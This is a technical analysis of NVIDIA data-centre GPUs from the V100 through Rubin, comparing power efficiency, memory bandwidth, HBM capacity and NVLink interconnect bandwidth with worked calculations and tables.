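The B100 delivers 78% of the B200's throughput for 70% of its power. If both have the same number of active processing blocks, the B100's clock is 22% lower. That alone would reduce switching power from 1,000 W to 780 W. To reach 700 W, the square of the voltage would have to fall by another 10%, and so the voltage by about 5%. The real voltage reduction is probably larger, because the memory and NVLink run at the same bandwidth on both versions, so the lower clock does little to reduce their power.

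The computation gained from each additional watt falls quickly. The B100 delivers 2.5 TFLOP/s per watt at 700 W. The B200 uses 300 W more and adds 500 TFLOP/s, or 1.7 TFLOP/s per extra watt. The GB200 uses another 200 W and adds 250 TFLOP/s, or 1.25 TFLOP/s per extra watt.

The B100's lead over the H100 is also due in large part to its low clock speed, which lets it spread the same 700 W over twice as much silicon. This saves electricity but requires a more expensive chip, which is seldom worthwhile when power is easy to get. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 that sold for $30,000 in 2023 would use about $3,000 of electricity if it ran constantly at 700 W for five years. An owner with plenty of power would therefore rather run each chip fast.

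An owner with a fixed power supply has reason to run GPUs below their maximum power. Chu and colleagues report that several large cloud companies and AI labs do this to get more performance per watt. NVIDIA's *HGX B200 PCF Summary*, a carbon-footprint document, lists the B200's TDP as "configurable up to 1000 W", so owners can choose a lower setting. The efficiency in a specification table therefore describes only one of the chip's possible settings.

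### Rubin's efficiency depends on the number format

At its reported TDP of 2,300 W, Rubin delivers 1.74 TFLOP/s per watt in 16-bit formats, 23% less than the B200 and 30% less than the B100. NVIDIA has not confirmed that TDP, so the exact decline is uncertain, but the reported figure is plausible. The documentation for NVIDIA's power-management software gives a TDP of 227 kW for a 72-GPU Rubin rack at the highest power setting. Seventy-two GPUs at 2,300 W would account for 166 kW of that, leaving 61 kW for processors, switches and everything else.

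At the lower setting of 1,800 W, Rubin's 16-bit efficiency could reach at most 2.2 TFLOP/s per watt, and only if the chip held its full speed. According to Chu and colleagues, the higher setting raises the rack's power by 20% but its performance by much less. Tom's Hardware gives two reasons NVIDIA might accept that trade. Faster GPUs let a customer do the same job with fewer of them, which reduces network traffic, and a higher power limit lets NVIDIA sell more of the chips that need extra voltage to reach full speed.

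Rubin looks very different in the smaller formats.

| GPU | 16-bit TFLOP/s per watt | FP8 TFLOP/s per watt | FP4 TFLOP/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.41 | 2.8 | not supported |
| B100 | 2.50 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| B200 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Rubin at 2,300 W | 1.74 | 7.6 | 15.2 |

NVIDIA doubled the width of Rubin's Tensor Cores for FP8 and FP4 but left it unchanged for 16-bit numbers. Chu and colleagues interpret this as a bet that most training and inference will move to the smaller formats. Rubin is 69% more efficient than the B200 in both FP8 and FP4. In 16-bit formats, it is faster than the B200 but less efficient.

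Early inference results are better still. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) analyses tests that the cloud company CoreWeave ran on a pre-production Rubin rack. At speeds up to 100 tokens (pieces of text) per second per user, Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt as a rack of B300-generation GPUs. At 200 tokens per second, it produced about four times as many. These tests used FP4 and benefited from Rubin's faster memory, so they are a poor guide to training efficiency.

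### From the chip to the site

A GPU's host processor, network equipment and cooling also use power. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* puts the total power at 1.37 kW for each H100, nearly twice the chip's own 700 W. For the B200, SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* gives 1.71 kW. The overhead is almost the same, at 670 W for the H100 and 710 W for the B200, so it is a smaller share of the B200's total. The B200 is 1.6 times as efficient as the H100 when only the chip's power is counted, and 1.8 times as efficient when the overhead is included.

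This overhead also cancels the B100's advantage. A B100 draws the same 700 W as an H100, so in an H100 server it should also need about 1.37 kW in all. That gives 1.28 TFLOP/s per watt, slightly less than the B200's 1.32. Running a chip slowly saves energy in the chip, but an operator then needs more servers for the same work, and the rest of each server still draws power.

NVIDIA's plan for 40,000 Rubin GPUs in 100 MW implies 2.5 kW per GPU and 1.6 TFLOP/s per watt, an apparent gain of 22% over the B200. NVIDIA bases the plan on an illustrative inference scenario in which the site uses only 10% more power than its computing equipment, and notes that testing is still in progress. The scenario would leave 91 MW for the equipment, but the GPUs alone would use 92 MW at their full power of 2,300 W each.

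A fairer comparison uses maximum ratings for both generations. NVIDIA rates the DGX B200 server at 14.3 kW, or 1.79 kW per GPU. That is already more than SemiAnalysis's all-in estimate, which is evidently not a worst-case figure. The Rubin rack's 227 kW comes to 3.15 kW per GPU. The table adds 10% to each for cooling and other site overhead.

| GPU and basis | Power per GPU (kW) | Dense 16-bit TFLOP/s per watt |
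|---|---|---|
| H100, SemiAnalysis estimate | 1.37 | 0.72 |
| B200, SemiAnalysis estimate | 1.71 | 1.32 |
| B200, maximum server rating plus 10% | 1.97 | 1.14 |
| Rubin, maximum rack rating plus 10% | 3.47 | 1.15 |
| Rubin, 40,000 GPUs in 100 MW | 2.50 | 1.60 |

At maximum ratings, Rubin and the B200 are almost equally efficient at 16 bits, but Rubin is still 2.2 times as efficient in FP4. Rubin shows a 22% gain at 16 bits only when its full speed is divided by a power budget too small for every GPU to run at that speed at once.

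NVIDIA's budget can still work, because GPUs often draw less than their TDP. NVIDIA cautions that TDP is "not a prediction of observed workload power". During a job, a GPU alternates between calculating and waiting for memory, for other GPUs or for the system to save its progress. The cloud provider Vultr measured about 140 W for each idle B200 and up to 1,000 W under load. NVIDIA's software monitors these differences and shifts unused power to the GPUs that need it. In one inference test, NVIDIA reduced the power it reserved for a Rubin rack, which is rated at 227 kW, from 136 kW to 101 kW without losing throughput.

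Training leaves less room for this, since many GPUs work hard at the same moment. NVIDIA says that a site with mostly training work may have to start with fewer racks. According to ServeTheHome, the company reported at the Hot Chips conference that smoothing out power spikes lowers a Rubin rack's peak power by 13% during language-model training, which is much less than the saving in the inference test.

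For a training cluster, the maximum rating is therefore the safer basis. At that rating, 100 MW supports about 28,800 Rubin GPUs. NVIDIA's figure of 40,000 is 39% higher, in line with its claim that power management makes room for up to 40% more GPUs. In a representative budget for a 100 MW site, NVIDIA assigns 20 MW to facility overhead, so the site uses 25% more power than its equipment. At that ratio, the number of GPUs at maximum rating falls to about 25,400. Forecasts of cluster power need to state which GPU power rating and facility overhead they assume.

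Poor utilisation lowers a GPU's average power draw, but it lowers speed proportionally more because the GPU still uses power when idle, so each joule buys less computation. A B200 that spends half its time at full speed and half idle would average 1,125 TFLOP/s at 570 W, or 1.97 TFLOP/s per watt, compared with 2.25 at full speed.

### The physical ceiling

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient chips could become with CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor), the transistor technology in practically all processors. They counted two costs for each operation:

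energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Switching transistors uses Q × N of energy, where Q is the energy of one switch and N is the number of switches. Charging the wires uses C × L × N × V², where C is now the capacitance per metre and L is the average wire length. This assumes one wire for each switch.

Thermodynamics sets a lower bound on Q. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A reliable transistor needs more, so Ho and colleagues used a range from 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules. For N, they started from a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, of which roughly a tenth switch at each clock tick. They therefore took 30 switches as the minimum and allowed up to 3,000 to cover control circuits and other overhead. In the middle of these ranges, 300 switches at 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, and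 the wires use about the same amount again.

They then drew many random combinations from the ranges. The resulting ceiling had a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of a factor of 5 in either direction. To compare this with the H100, they assumed that the energy per operation rises with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The ceiling is then 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency.

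By the same calculation, the ceiling is about 118 times the B100's efficiency. If efficiency kept rising sixfold every seven years, as it did from the V100 to the B100, chips would reach the ceiling about 19 years after the B100. That would change to 12 years if the ceiling were five times lower, or 25 years if it were five times higher. Rubin has more headroom in FP4, about 310-fold at 2,300 W, than in 16-bit formats, where it has about 170-fold. The difference arises because Rubin gains only a factor of 8.75 from moving to FP4, rather than the 16 that the square rule predicts.

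Much of the room for improvement lies in circuits that do no arithmetic. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier might need about 4,800. Some of the remaining transistors support other number formats, and many handle control and data movement. A more specialised chip could drop some of this circuitry, but it would run fewer kinds of program.

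The estimate also depends heavily on voltage. Across its range of 0.1 to 0.6 V, the energy used by the wires varies by a factor of 36, and if practical chips need 0.5 V, the true ceiling is probably below the central figure. Other technologies could exceed that ceiling, but they would require major changes to the hardware. The calculation assumes that chips turn the energy of each switch into heat, as they do now, so it excludes reversible designs that would recover some of it. It also excludes analogue circuits, optical links and chips that calculate inside their memory.

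The most optimistic assumption for a complete GPU is about memory, because the calculation covers only short wires like those inside an arithmetic unit. At the estimated ceiling, a 4-bit operation would use about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules. Reading one 4-bit number from memory at today's 5 picojoules per bit would use as much energy as 94,000 such operations. GPUs can approach the ceiling only if memory access also uses far less energy, or if programs use each number many more times after loading it.

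## Has memory bandwidth kept up with compute?

From the V100 to the B100, memory bandwidth rose 8.9-fold while peak dense 16-bit throughput rose 14-fold. Extending the comparison to Rubin gives increases of 21-fold and 32-fold. Bandwidth fell behind almost entirely between the A100 and the H100, in 2022, and has since grown faster than 16-bit compute.

The balance matters because a processor can only calculate with numbers it has already loaded. If memory delivers them too slowly, the multipliers sit idle and raising peak compute doesn't make the processor any faster.

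### How HBM reaches its bandwidth

Conventional graphics memory consists of separate chips soldered around the processor, and the circuit board has room for only a few hundred data wires between those chips and the processor. NVIDIA's M40, from the generation before HBM, had 384. HBM stacks memory dies and connects them vertically through the silicon. Each stack sits millimetres from the processor on a shared base layer with much finer wiring, so it can have a thousand or more data connections. The P100 of 2016, NVIDIA's first GPU with HBM, had 4,096 in total. According to NVIDIA, this design also saves a lot of power and space.

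Bandwidth is the product of three numbers, divided by 8 to convert bits to bytes:

bandwidth = stacks × data connections per stack × bits per second on each connection ÷ 8

The V100 has eight 512-bit memory controllers, two for each memory stack (NVIDIA, 2017), so each of its four stacks has 1,024 data connections, or pins. The memory clock runs at 877.5 MHz and each pin carries two bits per cycle, or 1.755 gigabits per second (Gb/s). The total bandwidth is 4 × 1,024 × 1.755 ÷ 8 = 899 GB/s, which NVIDIA rounds to 900.

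| GPU | Memory type | Stacks | Pins per stack | Rate per pin (Gb/s) | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | HBM2 | 4 | 1,024 | 1.76 | 0.9 |
| A100 80 GB | HBM2e | 5 | 1,024 | 3.19 | 2.04 |
| H100 | HBM3 | 5 | 1,024 | 5.23 | 3.35 |
| B100 and B200 | HBM3e | 8 | 1,024 | 7.81 | 8 |
| Rubin | HBM4 | 8 | 2,048 | 9.38 | 19.2 |

The pin rates below the V100's come from dividing each GPU's published bandwidth by its number of pins.

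Most of the growth in memory bandwidth came from faster pins. Over the nine years from the V100 to Rubin, the pin rate rose 5.3-fold, while the number of stacks and the width of each stack both doubled. From the V100 to the A100, pins became 1.8 times as fast, and a fifth stack raised bandwidth by another factor of 1.25. The 1.6-fold gain from the A100 to the H100 came entirely from faster pins. Blackwell's 2.4-fold gain came from 1.6 times as many stacks and pins 1.5 times as fast. Rubin also gained a factor of 2.4, mostly because HBM4 doubled the interface width, with pins only 1.2 times as fast.

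The number of stacks depends on the size of the processor, because each stack needs its own stretch of the chip's edge. The A100 and H100 designs have room for six stacks, but NVIDIA used only five. It fitted the sixth on the H100 but disabled it, according to *NVIDIA Hopper GPU Architecture and H100 Accelerator Announced*. Blackwell's second die lengthened the edge and made room for eight. The die therefore raised both compute and bandwidth, which is a large part of why memory kept pace in that generation. Rubin also has two large dies and eight stacks, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reports, so its gain had to come from the memory itself. Doubling the width again would require another new memory standard.

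The pin rate is the hardest of the three numbers to predict before a GPU ships, because it depends on what memory makers can produce. NVIDIA announced the H100 with 4.8 Gb/s pins and about 3 TB/s, then shipped it at 3.35 TB/s. For Rubin, NVIDIA instead cut its preliminary figure of 22 TB/s to 19.2 TB/s.

Bandwidth comparisons also depend on the version of each GPU. At the H100's launch, NVIDIA described its memory bandwidth as effectively twice that of the A100. The comparison used the original 40 GB A100, which had 1.56 TB/s. NVIDIA had already released an 80 GB A100 with faster memory, and the H100 that shipped had only 1.6 times the bandwidth of that version.

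### The roofline rule

Whether a program needs more bandwidth or more compute depends on how many operations it performs on each byte it loads. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* derives the rule from two times:

memory time = bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth

compute time = operations ÷ peak throughput

A GPU can load data for one part of a job while it calculates another, so the job takes as long as the greater of the two. Compute time is greater when

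operations ÷ bytes moved > peak throughput ÷ memory bandwidth

A program's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it performs per byte it moves to or from memory. The program is compute-bound if its intensity is above the chip's compute-to-bandwidth ratio and memory-bound if it is below. That ratio is 139 FLOP per byte for the V100 (125 trillion FLOP per second ÷ 900 billion bytes per second) and 295 for the H100. A memory-bound program can run no faster than its arithmetic intensity multiplied by the bandwidth. On a graph of speed against intensity, this limit rises in a straight line until it meets the flat line of peak throughput. The shape resembles a roof, so engineers call the method the roofline model.

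Text generation for a single user is heavily memory-bound. A language model produces one token at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read nearly all the model's weights. It uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition, so with 16-bit (two-byte) weights the arithmetic intensity is 1 FLOP per byte. For a model with 8 billion parameters, an H100 takes 4.8 milliseconds to read the 16 GB of weights, but only 0.016 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. It can generate at most about 209 tokens per second, using 0.3% of its peak compute. A V100 would take 17.8 milliseconds per token, and Rubin could take 0.83. This 21-fold speedup matches the increase in memory bandwidth, and the 32-fold increase in compute has no effect.

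Serving several users together raises the arithmetic intensity, because the GPU can use each weight for all of them after loading it once. With 100 users, the intensity for the weights is about 100 FLOP per byte. An H100 would need 295 users to reach its ratio of compute to memory bandwidth. Attention does not benefit in the same way, because each user has a separate key-value cache, where the model stores intermediate results for every token so far to avoid recomputing them. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) explains that attention during generation therefore stays memory-bound however many users share the GPU. Reading the user's prompt is compute-bound, because the model processes all of its tokens in parallel.

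Training also processes thousands of tokens in parallel, so it mostly consists of large matrix products. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes 2n³ operations. The GPU reads two matrices and writes a third, moving 3n² numbers of two bytes each, so the intensity is 2n³ ÷ 6n² = n/3. For n = 8,192 this gives 2,730 FLOP per byte, more than nine times the H100's ratio. The H100 takes 1.1 milliseconds to do the arithmetic and could move the data in 0.12 milliseconds. At 16 bits, multiplying square matrices is compute-bound on an H100 if they have more than about 890 rows, and on Rubin if they have more than about 625.

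The result changes with a narrower matrix. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* gives the example of multiplying an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix by one with only 128 columns. The intensity is 124 FLOP per byte, just below the V100's ratio of peak compute to memory bandwidth, so the V100 could still reach 89% of its peak. On the same multiplication, the H100 could reach at most 42% of its peak and Rubin at most 60%. The H100 would finish it 3.7 times as fast as the V100, although its peak is 7.9 times as high.

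These calculations assume that the GPU reads each input from HBM only once. In practice, it divides the output matrix into tiles and loads the inputs separately for each tile. For a tile of 256 × 128 numbers, one of the most efficient sizes in NVIDIA's software, each step loads 384 numbers (768 bytes) and performs 65,536 floating-point operations. That is 85 FLOP per byte, too few to keep even a V100's compute units fully busy if every load came from HBM.

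However, neighbouring tiles share inputs, so many loads can come from the cache, a smaller, faster memory on the processor. The V100's cache supplies 3.1 TB/s, and at that speed 40 FLOP per byte is enough to keep the chip busy. NVIDIA enlarged the cache from 6 MB on the V100 to 40 MB on the A100 and 50 MB on the H100. It also let groups of processing blocks on the H100 exchange data directly, which NVIDIA says is about seven times as fast as going through main memory. These changes raise a program's effective intensity without adding HBM bandwidth, so the ratios below overstate the problem for software that reuses data well.

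### The ratio from the V100 to Rubin

The table gives the compute-to-bandwidth ratio at 16 bits and in the smallest floating-point format that each GPU's Tensor Cores support.

| GPU | FLOP per byte at 16 bits | FLOP per byte in the smallest format | Uses per loaded number in the smallest format |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 139 | 139 (FP16) | 139 |
| A100 80 GB | 153 | 153 (FP16 or BF16) | 153 |
| H100 | 295 | 591 (FP8) | 295 |
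| B100 | 219 | 875 (FP4) | 219 |
| B200 | 281 | 1,125 (FP4) | 281 |
| Rubin | 208 | 1,823 (FP4) | 456 |

The ratio of 16-bit compute to memory bandwidth doubled between 2017 and 2022. Nearly all of the rise came between the A100 and the H100, when compute more than tripled but bandwidth grew by less than two-thirds. The ratio has not exceeded the H100's since. The B100 has a lower ratio than the B200 only because it runs the same chip more slowly with the same memory.

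The trend depends on which version of each GPU is used. The H200 has the same compute as the H100 but 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth, so its ratio is 206. The 40 GB A100 has a ratio of 201, compared with 153 for the 80 GB version. In both generations, NVIDIA released the new processor first and improved the memory later, which cut the ratio by a quarter or more. If the H200 replaced the H100 in the series, the ratio would rise with the B200 and then return to about the H200's level with Rubin. With either GPU, the 16-bit ratio has not grown overall since the Hopper generation, but the steep fall from 295 for the H100 to 208 for Rubin is partly due to the H100's unusually slow memory.

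In the smallest format, the ratio rose 13-fold from the V100 to Rubin. This exaggerates the strain on memory, because the same bandwidth delivers four times as many FP4 numbers as 16-bit ones. The last column corrects for this by counting the multiply-and-add steps the chip must perform with each number it loads to stay busy. For generating text, this is roughly the number of users the chip must serve at once, ignoring the key-value cache. The B200 needs 281 steps per number in any format, because halving the size of the numbers doubles both its arithmetic speed and the rate at which they arrive. This measure grew 3.3-fold from the V100 to Rubin. Counting the scaling factors in NVIDIA's 4-bit format would raise the FP4 figures for the B200 and Rubin by about an eighth but wouldn't change the pattern.

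Rubin is the first GPU in the table whose value in the last column differs from its 16-bit ratio. Its wider Tensor Cores speed up only the small formats, so FP8 and FP4 programs have to reuse each number about 456 times. The change began a year earlier with the B300 generation, for which NVIDIA lists up to 15 PFLOP/s of dense FP4 and the same 8 TB/s as the B200, or 1,875 FLOP per byte. Rubin's faster memory has kept the FP4 ratio from rising further.

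### How high is the memory wall?

The concern that memory will hold back computing predates the use of GPUs for AI. William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term "memory wall" in 1995. They considered a processor that finds 80% of its data in cache and fetches the other 20% from main memory. If each fetch takes more than five clock cycles, they argued, memory sets the speed of the whole program and a faster processor cannot help. Because processors were improving faster than memory, they expected most programs to reach this point eventually.

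Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI and Memory Wall* that AI has now reached the memory wall, where memory bandwidth limits performance more than compute does. They found that the peak compute of server hardware rose 60,000-fold in 20 years, while memory bandwidth rose only 100-fold. Compute thus grew 3.0-fold every two years and bandwidth 1.6-fold, so the ratio of compute to bandwidth grew by about 37% a year.

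Gholami and colleagues also timed three older language models on an Intel server processor. BERT-Base reads a whole text at once, whereas GPT-2 generates one token at a time. The two models have almost the same architecture and need a similar number of operations, but GPT-2 took much longer because it had to reload its weights for every token. The experiment isolates the effect of memory well, but it used only one text at a time. The researchers acknowledge that the result may not hold for large batches or for reading long prompts.

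Del Sozzo and colleagues found a similar trend for GPUs alone. Among NVIDIA's fastest data-centre GPUs of each year from 2007 to 2025, 16-bit throughput per unit of memory bandwidth grew by 30.2% a year, doubling every 2.6 years. At that rate, the ratio grows about 115-fold in 18 years.

Much of this growth came before or with the V100. The P100 of 2016 reached 21.2 TFLOP/s at 16 bits with 720 GB/s of bandwidth, a ratio of 29 FLOP per byte. A year later, the V100's Tensor Cores raised the ratio to 139, an increase that would take six years at the average rate. From the V100 to the B300 of 2025, the 16-bit ratio only doubled, growing about 9% a year.

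If the ratio had grown by 30.2% a year from the V100, it would have reached about 1,500 FLOP per byte in 2026. Rubin's 16-bit ratio is only 208, but its FP4 ratio is 1,823. The long-run trend has therefore continued only if we count the move to smaller formats, which also reduces the bytes each program has to load. Gholami and colleagues are right about the past 20 years and about generating text in small batches, but their trend poorly describes 16-bit training hardware since 2022.

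Memory still slows training down, because a training run also includes many small steps between the matrix products. One common step, which replaces every negative number with zero, has an intensity of 0.25 FLOP per byte. Another, which rescales the values in each layer, has an intensity of less than 10. Both are memory-bound on every GPU in the table. If a training run on V100s spends 80% of its time on compute-bound matrix products and 20% on memory-bound steps, then on H100s the products would run 7.9 times as fast and the other steps 3.7 times as fast. The whole run would be 6.5 times as fast, and the memory-bound steps would take 35% of the time. On Rubin GPUs at 16 bits, their share would fall to 27%. Programmers can reduce this share by combining several steps, so that the GPU loads the data once for all of them.

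A forecast of training compute can therefore start from peak throughput, with some allowance for memory-bound steps, but a forecast of how much text the same GPUs can generate should start from memory bandwidth.

### Capacity

HBM capacity rose from 16 or 32 GB on the V100 to 80 GB on the H100 and 288 GB on Rubin. From the V100 to Rubin, each stack grew from 4 or 8 GB to 36 GB, and the number of stacks doubled. Total capacity grew 9-fold from the larger V100 and 18-fold from the smaller one, less than bandwidth or compute in both cases. Rubin can read its entire memory in 15 milliseconds, while the 32 GB V100 needed 36 milliseconds.

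During training, a GPU has to store the model's weights and the intermediate results used to work out how each weight should change. Developers can save memory by discarding most of these results and recalculating them later. Gholami and colleagues report that this can cut memory use by up to a factor of five while increasing computation by 20%. The method makes sense when compute is more plentiful than memory, but the extra operations add to the chip's total work without adding useful training.

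When a GPU generates text, its memory capacity limits how many users can share it. Patel and Singh calculate that the key-value cache of Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, takes up 0.54 GB for each user with a 4,000-token conversation. An H100 would need to serve 295 users at once to use its full compute on the weights, but their caches alone would take up 158 GB. With the 16 GB of weights loaded, an H100 has room for about 119 users. Generating one token for each user requires reading the full memory, which takes 24 milliseconds, so the GPU can generate about 5,000 tokens per second in total, at less than a tenth of its peak compute. Rubin has room for about 506 users and could generate about 34,000 tokens per second, 6.8 times as many as the H100, although its peak 16-bit compute is only four times as high.

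## How has NVLink bandwidth grown?

NVLink bandwidth per GPU rose sixfold, from 300 GB/s on the V100 to 1,800 GB/s on the B100. Over the same seven years, peak dense 16-bit throughput rose 14-fold and memory bandwidth 8.9-fold, so NVLink bandwidth grew the most slowly of the three. With Blackwell, NVIDIA also began to sell racks that connect 72 GPUs by NVLink, compared with eight in a typical server. One rack has 18 times the total NVLink bandwidth of an H100 server, although the bandwidth per GPU is only twice as high.

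### Why GPUs exchange data during training

A large model does not fit in one GPU's memory, and training it on one would take far too long. Developers therefore divide the work among many GPUs, and how they divide it determines how much data the GPUs exchange and how quickly it must arrive.

With data parallelism, every GPU holds a copy of the model and works on different examples, calculating gradients that indicate how each of the model's numbers should change to suit those examples. An operation called an all-reduce then adds up the gradients from all the GPUs and gives each GPU the total, so that every copy makes the same change. Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, point out that this exchange does not block computation, because a GPU can send the gradients of one layer while it calculates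 those of the next.

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices of a single layer across several GPUs. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (Kundu, Guo et al., 2024) describes the usual method for the feed-forward part of a layer, which multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple function to each result and multiplies by a second matrix. With eight GPUs, each holds an eighth of the first matrix's columns and the matching eighth of the second matrix's rows. Each GPU can do both multiplications without contacting the others, but its output is only a partial sum, so an all-reduce adds the eight outputs together. Attention also ends in an all-reduce, so each layer needs two in the forward pass (from input to output) and two more in the backward pass, which calculates the gradients.

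With tensor parallelism, the GPUs have to wait for the complete sum of their partial results before starting the next step of the model. Processing more tokens at once does not help, because the calculation and the exchange grow in proportion. With data parallelism, the size of the gradients does not depend on the number of tokens, so a larger batch gives the GPUs more time for the same exchange. Developers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism within an NVLink domain and use slower networks for data parallelism.

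### Links and rates

A GPU's NVLink bandwidth is its number of links times the bandwidth per link. The last column of the table is peak dense 16-bit throughput divided by NVLink bandwidth.

| GPU | Links | GB/s per link | NVLink bandwidth (GB/s) | FLOP per NVLink byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 6 | 50 | 300 | 417 |
| A100 | 12 | 50 | 600 | 520 |
| H100 | 18 | 50 | 900 | 1,099 |
| B100 | 18 | 100 | 1,800 | 972 |
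| B200 | 18 | 100 | 1,800 | 1,250 |
| Rubin | up to 36 | 83 if all 36 are active | 3,000 | 1,333 |

All the bandwidths are totals for both directions. A V100 link carries 25 GB/s each way, so the GPU's six links can together send at most 150 GB/s. The GPU performs 833 operations in the time it takes to send one byte at that rate.

Rubin's row is less certain than the others. NVIDIA originally listed up to 36 links and 3,600 GB/s, or 100 GB/s per link. *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reported that NVIDIA later lowered the total to 3,000 GB/s, which could mean slower links or only 30 active ones.

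NVLink bandwidth tripled from the V100 to the H100 because NVIDIA quadrupled the data rate of each pair of wires, even though it used fewer pairs. A V100 link uses eight pairs in each direction, at about 25 gigabits per second (Gb/s) per pair. NVIDIA doubled the rate per pair and halved the number of pairs per link on the A100, then did both again on the H100, where each electrical pulse has four possible levels and so carries two bits. Although the H100 has three times as many links as the V100, it therefore has only 36 pairs in each direction, compared with 48.

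The ratio of compute to NVLink bandwidth tripled from the V100 to the B200. Most of the increase came between the A100 and the H100, when compute grew 3.2-fold and NVLink bandwidth only 1.5-fold. As with memory, the B100's ratio is lower than the B200's only because its clock is slower.

These ratios overstate the H100's disadvantage in tensor parallelism, because NVIDIA also changed how the GPUs add up their results. A100 GPUs do the additions themselves and then send the totals to one another. For the H100, NVIDIA added arithmetic units to the NVLink switches, the chips that pass data between GPUs. Each GPU can send its numbers to the switches once and receive the finished sum, which roughly halves the traffic. NVIDIA says that an eight-GPU H100 server has three times the effective all-reduce bandwidth of an A100 server, which nearly matches the growth in compute. The improvement applies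 only when the GPUs combine numbers, not when each GPU needs different data.

Smaller number formats put more strain on Rubin's links than on the B200's. If GPUs both calculate and exchange numbers in FP4, each number takes up half a byte. The B200 then performs 2,500 operations in the time NVLink takes to move one number, the same as with 16-bit numbers. Rubin performs about 5,800, compared with about 2,700 at 16 bits. If developers keep the exchanged numbers at 16 bits to preserve accuracy, Rubin's FP4 figure rises to about 23,000.

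### From eight GPUs to 72

The V100 datasheet (NVIDIA, 2017) describes groups of up to eight GPUs. Each V100 has only six links, so in a group of eight it cannot connect directly to all seven others, and the bandwidth between any two GPUs depends on how many links join them. According to a 2018 NVIDIA talk on the company's first NVLink switch, the switch lets any two GPUs use their full bandwidth because each GPU spreads its data over all six links.

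Before Blackwell's 72-GPU rack, ordinary servers connected at most eight GPUs by NVLink, but NVIDIA also designed larger systems. Its DGX-2 of 2018 connected 16 V100s, and an optional switch system for the H100 could connect up to 256 GPUs. In the H100 system, each GPU could use only half its NVLink bandwidth, or 450 GB/s, for traffic between servers, but this was still 4.5 times what the ordinary network provided. NVIDIA nonetheless now describes eight GPUs as the largest NVLink domain before Blackwell's rack, and its newer comparison of NVLink generations lists only eight-GPU domains for the H100.

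The GB200 NVL72, a Blackwell rack, contains 18 switch chips. Each GPU has one link to each switch chip, so data travels between any two GPUs through a single switch at full speed. To keep the links short, NVIDIA had to fit all 72 GPUs into one liquid-cooled rack that draws 120 to 130 kW.

| System | GPUs in the domain | Total NVLink bandwidth (TB/s) | Dense 16-bit PFLOP/s | HBM (TB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
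| V100 server | 8 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.26 |
| A100 server | 8 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 0.64 |
| H100 server | 8 | 7.2 | 7.9 | 0.64 |
| B200 server | 8 | 14.4 | 18 | 1.4 |
| GB200 rack | 72 | 130 | 180 | 13.4 |
| Rubin rack | 72 | 216 | 288 | 20.7 |

From the V100 server to the GB200 rack, total NVLink bandwidth grew 54-fold and bandwidth per GPU grew 6-fold, while total compute grew 180-fold. Adding GPUs to the domain raises compute and bandwidth by the same factor, so it doesn't change the balance between calculation and communication on each GPU. It does let more GPUs hold parts of the same model before any data has to cross a slower network. B100 and B200 servers have the faster links but not the larger domain. Rubin keeps the 72-GPU domain, and larger ones won't arrive until NVIDIA's delayed Kyber rack.

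Mixture-of-experts models benefit most directly from having more GPUs connected by NVLink. Each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. If the experts are on different GPUs, a token on any GPU may need to go to any other. A model with experts on 72 GPUs would send most of this traffic over the network between servers if each server held eight GPUs, but can send all of it over NVLink in a 72-GPU rack.

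### One layer on a server and in a rack

The effect of both changes depends on how developers split a layer. One example is a layer that represents each token by 8,192 values (its hidden size), which is typical of a model with 70 billion parameters. In a standard design, this layer has 12 × 8,192² parameters, or 805 million. In this example, the GPUs process a text of 8,192 tokens in 16-bit numbers at their full rated speed.

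The forward pass takes two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 805 million × 8,192 = 13.2 trillion operations. This excludes attention's comparisons between tokens, which would add at most a sixth. Eight H100s, each running at 989 TFLOP/s, finish these operations in 1.67 milliseconds.

The layer's activations (the intermediate results that pass from step to step) take up 8,192 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or 134 MB. In a ring all-reduce, each GPU passes pieces of this data to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes them on. Once the sums are complete, they go around the ring again. Kundu and colleagues give a formula for the time with N GPUs. Without its term for the short delay on each message, it is

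exchange time = 2 × (N − 1) ÷ N × data ÷ bandwidth

The calculation uses one-way bandwidth because every GPU sends and receives at the same time. For eight H100s, one exchange takes 2 × 7/8 × 134 MB ÷ 450 GB/s = 0.52 milliseconds, so the two exchanges in the layer take 1.04 milliseconds. The table shows the same calculation for the GB200, using 2,500 TFLOP/s and 900 GB/s each way.

| GPUs that share the layer | Calculation (ms) | Exchange (ms) | Total (ms) |
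|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s in a server | 1.67 | 1.04 | 2.71 |
| 8 GPUs in a GB200 rack | 0.66 | 0.52 | 1.18 |
| All 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

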